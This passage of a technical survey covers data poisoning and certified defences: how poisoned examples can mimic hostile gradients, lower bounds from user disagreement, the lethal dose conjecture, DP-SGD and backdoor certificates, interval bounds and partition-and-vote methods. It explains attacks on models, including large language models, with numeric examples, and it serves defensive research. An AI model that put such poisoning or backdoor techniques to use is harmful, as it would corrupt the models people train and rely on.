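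These attacks manipulate gradients directly. Hoang justifies this by gradient inversion, but a fixed set of poisoned examples generally couldn't produce the gradient the attack needs at every step.

A shortage of honest data probably explains part of the damage in linear regression. As the previous section showed, a constant gradient error shifts the parameters by that error divided by the curvature. With H honest examples and d Gaussian features, the smallest curvature is about (1 − √(d/H))². For 5,000 honest examples, it is 0.47 with 500 features, 0.09 with 2,500 and almost zero with 5,000, so even a tiny gradient error can then move the parameters a long way.

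Hoang concludes that trainers who expect poisoning should use fewer parameters. This lowers accuracy. In the linear regression experiment, the first 100 features account for 57% of the signal (the sum of the squared weights) and the first 1,000 account for 82%. A trainer who doesn't know which features matter most would lose more of the signal.

Hoang extends the argument to neural networks only informally. In a network that chooses among C labels, the gradients an input can produce span at most C dimensions, which suggests a threshold of order C·H²/P² parameters. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 100 honest examples per poisoned example, that would be a billion parameters, ignoring constant factors. Hoang expects the real threshold to be higher because network gradients are not isotropic, and notes that gradient inversion may fail.

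### When examples can imitate hostile gradients

Much of the theory on disagreement comes from work on Byzantine attacks. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues showed under what conditions this theory also applies to data poisoning. In their setting, each user trains a personal model, and a penalty keeps it close to a shared model.

If the penalty is the squared distance, the shared model is the average of the personal ones. Suppose three honest users have enough data to hold their slopes at 2, and an adversary wants a shared slope of −5. The adversary's personal slope has to be −26, since (2 + 2 + 2 − 26)/4 = −5. The adversary can achieve this with many copies of the example (1/13, −2), which is within the limits |x| ≤ 1 and |y| ≤ 2 from the first section.

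The general proof works the same way. It replaces the hostile gradients with a fixed personal model that has the same final effect, then generates enough examples labelled by that model for training to recover it. The theorem requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and hostile gradients that converge. It also requires that a user who supplies enough data always gets a personal model close to the one that labelled the data. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved this last property for linear and logistic regression.

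Deep networks generally lack it, because swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function the network computes. The theorem can still apply to the last layer if all other layers are fixed and the adversary can construct inputs that produce any required values at that layer.

The equivalence means that both kinds of attacker can reach the same targets, but some targets may be out of reach for both. If the penalty is the plain distance instead of its square, the shared model becomes the geometric median of the personal models, which stays at 2 in the example. Farhadkhani and colleagues tested both penalties on handwritten digits, with ten honest users who each had 6,000 images. The attacker wanted the model to label each digit as the next one. Its gradient attack succeeded against the squared distance but failed against the plain distance.

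They also turned the successful attack into data poisoning. The poisoning attack used 2,000 poisoned images against 60,000 honest ones, but those images had pixel values outside the valid range. An equally effective attack with valid images needed far more.

Bouaziz and colleagues later stressed that the equivalence covers only convex problems. They found that poisons can also severely harm neural networks, but their attacker could recompute the poisons at every step. The equivalence also doesn't cover the extra instability that Boudou and colleagues later found under Byzantine attack, because the poisoner in the equivalence can choose new data whenever an honest example changes.

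### Disagreement among honest users

Suppose three honest users send a gradient of −1 and three send 1, so the honest mean is 0. An adversary adds three more gradients of 1. SMEA averages the subset with the smallest variance, and because it has to withstand three bad inputs, it keeps six of the nine gradients. It chooses the six 1s and outputs 1, discarding the gradients from half of the honest users.

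The plain mean would be only 1/3, which fits the claim in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* that averaging can do better than robust aggregators on heterogeneous data. A Byzantine attacker could do even more damage by sending 2 three times, because SMEA would then average three 1s and three 2s and output 1.5. Boudou and colleagues use this construction to prove their lower bound for Byzantine attacks.

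No method can remove this weakness entirely. Farhadkhani and colleagues showed in 2022 that if F of N users are bad, the guaranteed error of the shared model is at least F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models. With 1% bad users, that is about 1% of the distance. More data from each user doesn't lower this bound. In 2024, Farhadkhani and colleagues proved a limit on average loss that also grows with heterogeneity.

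### The argument that large models cannot be secured

In *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) argue much more broadly that large models trained on user data can't be both highly accurate and secure.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that developers who want the most data have to use text from people they can't vet. English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people who each type 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in a decade. These people also disagree, and collecting more sentences from each of them wouldn't change that. Asked to complete "the greatest of all time tennis player is", some would write Roger Federer and others Serena Williams. Training repeatedly averages such users' gradients, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider it unlikely to be easier to secure than the estimation of a mean.

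If N users send vectors of length at most Δ and f of the users are malicious, no method for estimating the mean can guarantee an error below fΔ/(N − f). The proof uses the same kind of two-case argument as the lower bounds in earlier sections.

For one malicious user in a thousand and a model with D = 10¹² parameters, El-Mhamdi and colleagues put the unavoidable squared error at 10⁶. The size of this figure depends on their assumption that Δ grows as √D, which makes Δ a million. The error itself is the square root of 10⁶, or 1,000, which is 0.1% of that length. Spread evenly over all parameters, it would be 0.001 in each, while the vectors' own coordinates have a typical size of 1.

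Even the plain mean comes close to this limit. If no vector is longer than Δ, f malicious users can move the mean by at most 2fΔ/N, about twice the lower bound. The theorem therefore shows that a thousandth of the users can always have roughly a thousandth of the influence. It doesn't show that this much influence is dangerous, though it may be, since the influence can recur at every step and target one behaviour.

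El-Mhamdi and colleagues call heterogeneity the bottleneck. They accept that a majority of honest users can secure training if they all supply enough data from the same distribution. But they say this condition rarely holds for large models, and that cheap fake accounts may even make honest users a minority.

Limits on estimating means also don't necessarily apply to language models. A method that solves every learning problem must be able to estimate means, but a method for language models doesn't have to solve every learning problem. A language model can also give each tennis player a probability instead of choosing one. If 1,000 people have completed the sentence, one fake completion changes these probabilities by about 0.1 percentage points, but if only three people have, the fake is a quarter of the evidence.

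### Facts that rest on few examples

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) proposed a general rule for such cases in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. They conjecture that if even the most data-efficient training method needs n clean examples to predict a particular input's label reliably, then no defence trained on N examples can withstand more than N/n poisons aimed at that input, up to a constant factor. The conjecture assumes that the adversary knows the distribution of clean data and can delete examples as well as add them. It excludes methods that ignore the data, such as one that always answers "cat", because no poison can influence them.

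If a dataset of a million examples covers 10,000 unrelated questions equally often, each question appears about 100 times. Suppose the answer given is always correct. A random sample has to contain about 23,000 examples to include a given question with 90% probability, so N/n is about 43. The adversary can delete all 100 copies of the question, which leaves no evidence, or add 100 copies with the same wrong answer, which creates a tie. Either way, the adversary only has to make changes equal to 0.01% of the dataset. With two million examples, the adversary would need twice as many changes but the same percentage.

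Wang and colleagues proved the rule for this kind of memorisation. They also proved it for a task with k groups of inputs and k labels, in which training only has to learn which label belongs to which group. Learning a group's label takes on the order of k clean examples, and poisoning a fraction of order 1/k of the dataset is enough to defeat any defence.

Their more general argument again uses total variation distance. If two distributions that call for different predictions are a distance v apart, an adversary can disguise one as the other by changing a fraction v of the examples on average. Even without an attack, telling them apart takes at least on the order of 1/v examples.

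The conjecture can fail when labels are noisy, because changing the answer can take many more poisons than it predicts. Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes", but only 51% of honest examples give it. A majority vote then needs about 4,100 examples to be right 90% of the time. For a dataset of a million such examples, the conjecture would put the limit near 244 poisons (a million divided by 4,100), up to a constant factor. But honest "yes" votes outnumber honest "no" votes by about 20,000, so a simple vote over the whole dataset can withstand almost 20,000 added poisons. The ratio between the two limits grows without bound as the honest majority shrinks and the dataset grows, so no constant factor can make the conjecture true.

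The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' result for classes with Gaussian features. They give a lower bound on the number of clean examples that an input near the boundary between two classes requires, but the true number can be far higher. Their attack on such inputs works, but may need many more poisoned examples than N/n.

Wang and colleagues also argue that, if the conjecture holds, training separate models on separate parts of the data and taking their majority vote is a close to optimal defence. In the yes-or-no example, 244 models with about 4,100 examples each would withstand only about 100 poisons. As with the median-of-means, splitting the data gives each poison more influence.

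Using scarce data more efficiently can still strengthen this defence. Wang and colleagues trained image classifiers on randomly altered copies of their training images, so that each model needed less data for the same accuracy. This let them split the data into more parts, and the number of poisoned examples that the vote provably withstood roughly doubled for images of everyday objects and more than tripled for traffic signs.

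Even where the rule holds, it concerns one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that the same poisons may not be able to affect many inputs at once. In the example with 10,000 questions, an adversary can create a tie on one answer by adding 100 examples, but needs a million to create ties on all the answers.

### Limits on inputs, regularisation and grouping by source

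Limiting the inputs prevents a single poisoned example from controlling ordinary linear regression, but it doesn't remove the effect of model size, because Hoang's argument depends on the directions of the gradients, not their lengths. Hoang also suggests that adversaries who can change only labels do about √D times less harm, because they can't align their features. This makes sense for the clipped mean, where the poisoned examples have to push in the same direction. But the attack on the geometric median in linear regression works with random features, so controlling the labels is enough to create the resting point.

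Regularisation adds a pull towards zero, equal to λ times the parameter vector, after aggregation. The clipped mean has length at most C, the clipping limit, so no resting point can lie farther than C/λ from zero. With C = 1 and λ = 0.01, this rules out targets more than 100 from zero. The pull also stops slow drift, so the unused parameter that reached 100 in the first section's clipping example would level off at 1. The adversary can still reach targets close to zero, and a larger λ pulls honest parameters further from their best values.

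A trainer can also combine all the examples from one source into a single gradient before applying a robust aggregator. What matters then is how many sources are hostile, however many poisons each one supplies. Honest gradients also become more informative because each averages many examples. Hoang expects the threshold for model size to rise in proportion to the number of examples per source, so 100 examples from each would allow about 100 times as many parameters. Hoang has not proved this. Disagreement between sources would also weaken the protection.

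Grouping also helps with rare facts. If each source has one vote on a question, a website that posts a wrong answer 100 times counts once. But an adversary with 100 accounts still has 100 votes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues therefore call for ways to certify who supplies data, ideally with a single verifiable digital identity for each person.

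## Guarantees from clipping each gradient and adding noise

Clipping limits how far a poisoned example can push the model in one step, but small pushes can add up over thousands of steps. Adding random noise at every step as well makes it possible to bound the example's total effect over the whole run. With this bound, a few poisoned examples can only slightly change the probability that training produces any particular kind of model. Researchers designed this method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), to stop models from revealing their training data, but the same guarantee limits poisoning.

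### Clipping, summing and adding noise

Martín Abadi and colleagues introduced DP-SGD in 2016. Each step has four parts:

1. Put each training example in the batch with probability q, independently of the others.
2. Compute the gradient of each example in the batch and clip it to length C.
3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
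4. Divide by the expected batch size and update the parameters.

Clipping each gradient and adding noise amounts to aggregating with a clipped mean plus noise. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, trained image classifiers with a clipping norm of C = 1, a noise level of σ = 3 and an average batch of 128 examples. With these settings, adding one poisoned example to a batch moves the sum of the clipped gradients by at most 1, which is a third of the noise's standard deviation in any one direction.

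The noise is far larger than the gradients when measured over all directions together. The network, ResNet18, has about 11 million parameters, so the noise vector has a length of about 10,000, while the sum of 128 clipped gradients has a length of at most 128. Training can still work because the noise mostly cancels over many steps, while the gradients from unpoisoned examples point in partly similar directions. Pretraining the network on another image collection also helped.

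The guarantee requires each gradient to depend on only one training example. Batch normalisation, a common network component, breaks this requirement because it rescales values using averages over the batch, so a poisoned example can change the gradients of the other examples in its batch. Saxena and colleagues therefore fixed these averages at their values from the earlier training.

### Why clipping the whole batch is not enough

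Many ordinary training programs clip the average gradient of a batch instead of each example's gradient. This prevents very large steps but doesn't limit how much of a step comes from one example.

Suppose a batch has 99 clean examples, each with a gradient of 1, and one poisoned example with a gradient of −199. The mean is −1, so clipping it to a magnitude of 1 changes nothing, and the model takes a full-length step in the poisoned example's direction. If the program clips each gradient to a magnitude of 1 before averaging, the mean is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98.

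Replacing one of n gradients changes the mean by at most 2C/n with per-example clipping, but can change it by 2C with whole-batch clipping, however large the batch is. A program that clips the whole batch would therefore need n times as much noise to give the same guarantee.

Once the program has added the noise, it can apply momentum or rescale the update without weakening the guarantee, since these operations don't use the examples again.

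### A privacy guarantee as a limit on poisoning

Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible models,

P(training on D gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε · P(training on D′ gives a model in S) + δ

For privacy, S might contain the models that reveal a certain patient's record. For poisoning, D′ is the clean dataset and D contains one poisoned example. S might then contain all the models that misread a certain image or have a certain backdoor, so the guarantee covers targeted attacks, unlike the earlier bounds on average loss.

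The bound for several poisoned examples follows from changing one example at a time. If δ is zero (pure differential privacy), each change multiplies the probability of an outcome by at most e^ε, so k poisoned examples multiply it by at most e^(kε). The table shows this bound for ε = 0.1 and an outcome that has a 1% probability on clean data.

| Poisons | Largest factor | Largest chance of the outcome |
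|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |
| 50 | 148 | no limit |
| 250 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | no limit |

With 250 poisoned examples, the bound only constrains outcomes with a probability below one in 70 billion on clean data. For a given ε, this threshold doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so it is the same even if the 250 are among a billion examples.

DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, so its guarantee requires δ above zero. This adds the term δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1) to the bound for k poisoned examples. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the term exceeds 1 at 93 poisoned examples, and the bound then allows an outcome that was impossible on clean data to become certain. Under pure differential privacy, where δ is zero, such an outcome would remain impossible.

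### Early attacks and experiments

*Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) applies the group bound to an attacker who wants to reduce some quantity, such as the distance between the trained model and a target. If the quantity is never negative, k poisoned examples can't reduce its expected value below e^(−kε) times the expected value on clean data. At ε = 0.1, halving the expected value takes at least seven poisoned examples.

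Ma and colleagues also attacked two other kinds of private training, one that adds a random term to the loss and one that adds noise to the finished parameters. In one test with ε = 0.1, a classifier learned from 317 points in a plane. Changing ten points left the average cost at 3.43, and changing all 317 lowered it to 1.20. The theory allows far more damage, with 100 changes cutting the cost by a factor of up to 22,000. Ma and colleagues left open whether the bound is loose for these learners or better attacks exist.

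The attacks also worked on real data. Changing up to 100 of 310 patients' records pushed a private classifier towards labelling a small group of patients with spinal abnormalities as normal.

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, tested DP-SGD itself, often with so little noise that it gave no meaningful privacy guarantee. The experiments therefore mostly measure the effect of clipping. In one attack, the adversary added a single correctly labelled poisoned example when a trained model was trained again on its data, to make the model misclassify one chosen input. The table shows how often this succeeded, and its last column gives the share of the model's original accuracy lost to clipping.

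| Data and model | Success without clipping | Success with clipping | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records, logistic regression | 46.6% | 9.3% | under 10% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10), convolutional network | 50% | 21% | 48% |

Clipping helped because the gradients of the poisoned examples were unusually long. In one successful attack on the shopping data, they were on average 7.5 times as long as those of clean examples. With clipping and a little noise, the ratio fell to 1.1 and the attack failed.

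Against logistic regression on the shopping data, attacks with several poisoned examples still succeeded at least 94% of the time at every clipping limit. The strictest limit only raised the average number needed from 1.1 to 5.4. Heavy noise cut the success rate to 7%, but the model also lost 75% of its accuracy.

Clipping didn't reliably protect overall accuracy either. When Hong and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples equal to 40% of the clean data, clipping reduced the accuracy loss from 2.8% to 1.1%. Against a stronger attack of the same size, one clipping limit increased the accuracy loss from 17.8% to 21.7%. Many poisoned gradients can still add up in the same direction after each is clipped, and clipping also shortens the clean gradients that counteract them.

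### Counting poisons with a privacy profile

A training method satisfies many (ε, δ) pairs, with a larger δ for each smaller ε, so no single pair fully describes it. The privacy profile lists the smallest possible δ for every ε, and Saxena and colleagues use it to compute certificates for DP-SGD.

A simple calculation shows roughly how many poisons such a certificate can cover. Over T steps, a poison enters about qT batches, so it can shift the sum of all the steps by about qTC. The noise in that direction adds up to a standard deviation of σC√T. One poison therefore shifts the outcome by at most about

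q√T / σ

standard deviations of the noise. Saxena and colleagues observed that the exact analysis gives nearly the same result at their settings. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they trained for eight passes through the data. Then q is 0.00256, T is 3,125, and the shift per poison is 0.048.

Suppose that 99% of training runs on this data produce a model that labels a certain image "cat". In a Gaussian distribution, 99% of the probability lies below a point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. To lower the share of "cat" to 50%, an adversary therefore has to shift the distribution by that distance, which takes 49 poisons. The majority label is safe against any 48 additions or removals, about 0.1% of the dataset. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

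The group bound gives a weaker result for the same training. One run is roughly (0.15, 0.00001)-private, so k poisons can raise the chance of a label other than "cat" from 1% to at most 50% as long as e^(0.15k) stays below about 50, which holds for only up to 26 poisons. The profile gives a stronger bound because it uses all pairs (ε, δ) and analyses the changes together instead of one after another.

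These certificates apply to the majority vote of many models. A single model may be one of the 1% that get the image wrong, and 48 poisons could raise that share to nearly half. The trainer also has to estimate the 99% by training repeatedly, and establishing it with 99.9% confidence requires 688 separately trained models that all agree on the label.

More training weakens the certificate, which covers 48 poisons after eight passes through the data but only 35 after 15. If the batch size and the number of passes stay the same, the number of poisons covered grows only with the square root of the dataset's size. With 100 times as many images, the certificate would cover about 480 poisons, but these would make up only 0.01% of the data. Covering 1% of the original 50,000 images would take about ten times as much noise.

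Saxena and colleagues compute the exact profile numerically. R changes can combine additions and removals in R + 1 ways, and they check each combination separately. They prove that no certificate based only on the label probabilities and the noise mechanism can be better. They also found an error in a 2023 analysis by Shijie Liu and colleagues, which assumed that several poisons could move the clipped sum no farther than one poison could, but r poisons in the same batch can move it r times as far. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and MNIST's handwritten digits, the exact profile gave higher certified accuracy (the share of test images that the model labels correctly and the certificate covers) than the earlier type of analysis.

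To cover backdoors, Saxena and colleagues also add Gaussian noise to the image being classified. The certificate then limits the combined effect of the poisons and a trigger of a given size. In the same approximation, the squared shifts add. If the trigger changes the image by one standard deviation of the image noise, that leaves √(2.33² − 1) = 2.1 of the 2.33 standard deviations for the poisons, so the certificate covers 44 poisons instead of 48. If the trigger is larger than 2.33 standard deviations, there is no certificate, even without poisons. More image noise would let the certificate cover larger triggers but would make images harder to recognise.

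### Noise in the data instead of the gradients

In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) apply similar mathematics without clipping gradients. They draw a small random sample of the training set, called a bag, add noise to its images and sometimes to its labels, and train a model on it. They repeat this 10,000 times for MNIST or 1,000 times for CIFAR-10, then predict the class with the highest average probability across the models.

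An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are by averaging a function f of the ratio between their probabilities. A privacy profile consists of one family of such divergences. Rose and Oprea bound the divergence between the noisy bags from clean data and those from poisoned data. They compute a bound for each possible number of poisons in a bag, then average these bounds, weighted by how often each number occurs.

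The simplest f-divergence is the total variation distance. Suppose 1% of the training images are poisons and each bag contains 100 images, so about 63% of bags contain at least one poison. Without image noise, we have to assume that any poison can completely change a model, so the adversary could change the chance of a prediction by up to 63 percentage points. If the image noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the adversary can change each image by a length of at most 1, the total variation distance for a bag with one poison is at most 0.68 instead of 1. Averaged over all bags, the limit falls to 48 points. A label with a 99% chance then keeps at least a 51% chance, which is a majority, compared with 36% without image noise.

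In an experiment on ones and sevens from MNIST, certified accuracy was above 45% when 2% of the training images (about 260 of 13,000) were poisoned. The adversary could also add a trigger to the test image. An earlier method called RAB, which adds noise to the whole training set without drawing bags, gave no useful certificate when more than 0.5% of the images were poisoned. But a program that always answers "one" would get about 52% of these test images right however the training set was poisoned. The result at 2% therefore improves on RAB but does not show that the classifier would be useful under such an attack.

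The adversary in this test was also weak. Neither the poisons nor the trigger could change an image by a Euclidean distance of more than 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one black pixel white is a change of that size. In tests on all ten digits without triggers, image noise had almost no benefit over random bags alone once the permitted change was doubled. The certificates for DP-SGD, by contrast, cover training examples with any content.

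When the adversary could also change labels, Rose and Oprea obtained certificates for up to 3.5% poisoned examples on the ones and sevens. Adding noise to the labels improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two classes. Labels are the only source of information about the right answer, so changing them at random does a lot of harm.

### Turning robust estimators into private ones, and back

Robustness doesn't imply privacy, even though robust estimators limit the effect of many bad examples and private estimators limit the effect of any one example. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) gives two reasons. Robustness usually depends on assumptions about the honest data, while privacy has to hold for every dataset. Privacy also limits the effect of ordinary examples, not just outliers. The median, for example, withstands changes to almost half the values, but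 its worst-case sensitivity is unbounded.

Cynthia Dwork and Jing Lei proposed a way around this in 2009, called propose-test-release. *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (2026) describes a program that first checks privately that the estimate is stable on the data at hand, and releases the estimate with noise only if it is.

A newer conversion, the inverse sensitivity mechanism, works for any robust estimator. It scores each possible answer by the number of examples that would have to change for the estimator to give that answer. It then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score/2). Changing one example changes every score by at most 1, so the result is ε-private.

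The median of the whole numbers from 1 to 9 is 5. Changing one value can make it 6, and changing four can make it 9. If the possible answers are these nine numbers and ε is 1, the mechanism picks 5 27% of the time. But if each number occurs 11 times, moving the median to 6 takes six changes, and the mechanism picks 5 about 91% of the time. So an estimator needs little randomness to become private if even many bad examples can hardly change its output.

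Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, used this idea to obtain private estimators with the best possible trade-offs between accuracy, privacy and the amount of data for many high-dimensional problems. The main drawback is computing time, because the mechanism has to score every possible answer. They found fast versions only in special cases, including the mean and covariance of Gaussian data. These private estimators also withstand nearly the largest possible fraction of poisoned examples.

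A private algorithm is already robust to a number of poisons on the order of 1/ε, because the group bound limits what k poisons can do. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) gives conversions in both directions, from private to robust and back, for deciding which of two known distributions produced a sample. Up to constant factors, a private test on n examples withstands a fraction 1/(nε) of poisons, and a test that withstands a fraction η can be turned into a private one with ε = 1/(nη). Both conversions increase the number of examples by at most a constant factor. Withstanding 1% poisons among a million examples corresponds to an ε of about 0.0001, much stricter than the 0.1 in the earlier example.

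Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023) proved in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* that when the number of dimensions is small, the best error rates for private and robust estimation essentially match at this exchange rate. In general, their conversion from robust to private is optimal only up to a factor equal to the number of dimensions. That factor is a million for a model with a million parameters, so we can conclude little about neural networks from the general theorem.

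The conversions also extend limits on computation from robust algorithms to private ones. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses a theorem by Kristian Georgiev and Samuel Hopkins that turns private algorithms into robust ones. So if no fast algorithm can solve a problem robustly, none can solve it with the corresponding degree of privacy.

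## Certificates computed for a particular model and dataset

A certificate is a computed proof that a trained model would give the same answer to a particular input under any poisoning of a stated size. It is computed from the actual training data, so unlike a general theorem, it doesn't have to allow for the worst possible dataset. It also covers attacks nobody has invented yet, which no experiment can do. The certificates from privacy accounting in the previous section rely on random noise, but two other approaches need none. Abstract Gradient Training calculates how far poisons could move each parameter during training. Partition-and-vote methods train many models on separate parts of the data and count their votes.

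### An interval for every parameter

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, compute a lower and an upper limit for each parameter. These limits hold whichever n examples an adversary replaces, and whatever the replacements are. Training begins from fixed parameters, so at first the two limits are equal. Each step then updates them:

1. For each example in the batch, find the lowest and highest value that each coordinate of its gradient can take, given the current parameter intervals.
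2. Truncate every coordinate to the range from −κ to κ.
3. For the highest possible sum in a coordinate, leave out the n smallest values and add nκ. For the lowest, leave out the n largest and subtract nκ.
4. Divide by the batch size and move both ends of each parameter's interval accordingly.

The first operation uses interval arithmetic. For example, if a weight between −1 and 2 multiplies an input between 3 and 4, the product lies between −4 and 8.

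Here κ is a truncation limit, not the robustness coefficient κ of earlier sections. Unlike clipping, truncation limits each coordinate of a gradient separately, so a truncated gradient with d coordinates can still have a length of κ√d. For fixed parameters, replacing n of b examples changes each coordinate of the mean truncated gradient by at most 2nκ/b. The limits apply only if the model is trained with truncated gradients.

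Suppose a model predicts a·x, its slope a starts at 0, and all ten training examples are (1, 2). Every step uses all ten examples, the learning rate is 0.1, κ is 2, and the adversary may replace one example. In the first step, each unaltered example has gradient a − 2 = −2. The nine remaining examples add −18 to the gradient sum and the replacement adds between −2 and 2, so the mean lies between −2 and −1.6. The new slope is therefore between 0.16 and 0.20.

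In the second step, each honest gradient lies between −1.84 and −1.80, and the mean between −1.856 and −1.42. The program computes a lower bound on the new slope by combining the lowest old slope with the highest mean gradient, which gives 0.16 + 0.142 = 0.302. The upper bound is 0.20 + 0.1856, or about 0.386. No attack can reach either bound. The lower one, for example, requires a mean of −1.42, which is possible only if the old slope was 0.20, not 0.16. An attack can produce slopes only from 0.306 to 0.382.

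This small error compounds. In real training, the honest gradients narrow the gap between the highest and lowest slopes by 9% per step. The interval calculation doesn't track which gradient belongs to which slope, so in that calculation the same gradients widen the gap by 9% per step. The replaced example adds 0.04 to the gap in both cases.

| Step | Interval for the slope | Slopes the adversary can reach |
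|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.302 to 0.386 | 0.306 to 0.382 |
| 10 | 0.92 to 1.53 | 1.09 to 1.36 |
| 20 | 0.67 to 2.72 | 1.51 to 1.89 |
| 26 | −0.04 to 3.69 | 1.62 to 2.03 |

If the sign of the output determines the class, every positive input has a certificate after 25 steps. After 26 steps the interval includes negative slopes, so these inputs no longer have certificates, although no replacement could bring the slope below 1.6. With more than two classes, the program computes an interval for each class's score and issues a certificate if the predicted class's interval lies entirely above all the others.

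The calculation assumes that poisoning doesn't change the starting parameters, the order of the examples or settings such as the learning rate. It allows n replacements in every batch, but a certificate for the whole dataset covers only n replacements in total, since all n could fall in the same batch.

### How much the intervals overstate the danger

Models with many parameters add another source of error. The program picks the n worst examples separately for each parameter, although a real adversary has to replace the same n examples for all of them.

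Sosnin and colleagues measured the overall error in the intervals on a problem small enough to try every possible attack. It had 128 points in a plane, a classifier with ten parameters and one flipped label. After only 14 training steps, the widths of the ten parameters' intervals added up to 339.7. An exact calculation, which treated the whole of training as one optimisation problem, gave 15.3, so the intervals were about 22 times too wide. For every parameter, some label flip reached the exact limit.

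The exact calculation took 54 minutes, compared with 2.2 seconds for the intervals. Its number of variables grows with the network size, the batch size and the number of steps, so it is impractical for large models. Sosnin and colleagues also tried solving each step exactly while passing only intervals from one step to the next. The width was still 198.5, so more than half of the excess came from relationships between parameters that are lost when only intervals are passed on.

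### Results on larger datasets

For larger problems, Sosnin and colleagues used only the interval version and mostly considered adversaries who could change labels or slightly alter the data. They trained one network, with about 650 parameters, on two million records of household electricity use. The bounds on its error remained informative even when the adversary could slightly alter all 10,000 records in every batch.

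In another experiment, an image network pretrained on retinal scans learned to recognise a disease absent from its pretraining data. Fine-tuning changed only its last layers. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half of them showing the new disease. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the pretrained model, so beyond this point there was no proof that fine-tuning had helped.

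In *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training*, Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) let the adversary add and remove whole examples. In a similar experiment with retinal scans, well over 90% of test inputs had a certificate against a small number of changes. Lowering the truncation limit raised this share but reduced accuracy on the new disease, which ranged from about 60% to 86%. They also trained a network with about 77,000 parameters to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using 768 numbers that the language model GPT-2 produced for each review. Its accuracy was nearly 80%, and some reviews had certificates against up to 50 changes.

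These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. Any damage from poisoned pretraining data would already be in the starting parameters, which the calculation takes as given.

Computing the certificates is fast. Training on the film reviews took 55 seconds instead of 25. The main obstacle is that the guarantees weakened as training went on. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data. For handwritten digits, they trained a linear classifier for three steps, each on all 60,000 images.

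### One poison, one vote

In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) split the training set into k parts, train a separate submodel on each and combine the submodels' predictions by vote. Each example belongs to only one part, so a poisoned example can change at most one vote, however it affects the submodel trained on it. This bound requires no analysis of the training process.

Suppose 250 submodels vote on an image, with 150 for "cat", 90 for "dog" and ten for other animals. Each vote that switches from cat to dog narrows cat's 60-vote lead by two. After 29 switches, cat still leads 121 to 119. Thirty poisoned examples, each in a different part of the training set, could force a tie at 120. Levine and Feizi settle ties by a fixed order of the classes, so the certificate covers 29 poisoned examples if dog comes first in that order and 30 if cat does.

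As with the certificates for DP-SGD, replacing an example counts as two changes, so a certificate for 29 additions or removals covers only 14 replacements.

The trainer can compute the certificate without clean data. If 29 of the training examples are poisoned, the certificate covers their removal, so training on only the clean examples would have given the same answer.

The method works only if the part an example is assigned to depends only on the example itself. If examples were assigned to parts in turn, inserting one at the front would move all the others to new parts. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values, divide by k and use the remainder to choose the part. They also sort the examples within each part and fix the random seed, so that training on an unchanged part produces the same submodel. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026)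 extends the method to graphs, for example by putting each edge in exactly one part.

### The cost of small partitions

Splitting the data leaves each submodel with few examples. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs of everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and 43 kinds of German traffic signs. The last column shows how many training examples an attacker can add or remove while at least half of the test images provably keep their correct label.

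| Data | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of a submodel | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
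| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

The 509 changes for digits are 0.85% of the training set, compared with 0.018% for the nine changes for photographs. Digits are easy enough that 20 images can train a submodel that is right half the time, and the errors of 3,000 such submodels mostly cancel in the vote. Photographs and traffic signs require more examples per submodel. For traffic signs, doubling the number of parts doubles the number of votes but makes the submodels so much less accurate that the certificates shrink.

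More parts can still help against larger attacks, because k submodels can never withstand more than k/2 changes. With 250 parts, 34.0% of the photographs are certified to keep a correct label after 20 changes, compared with 19.4% with 50 parts.

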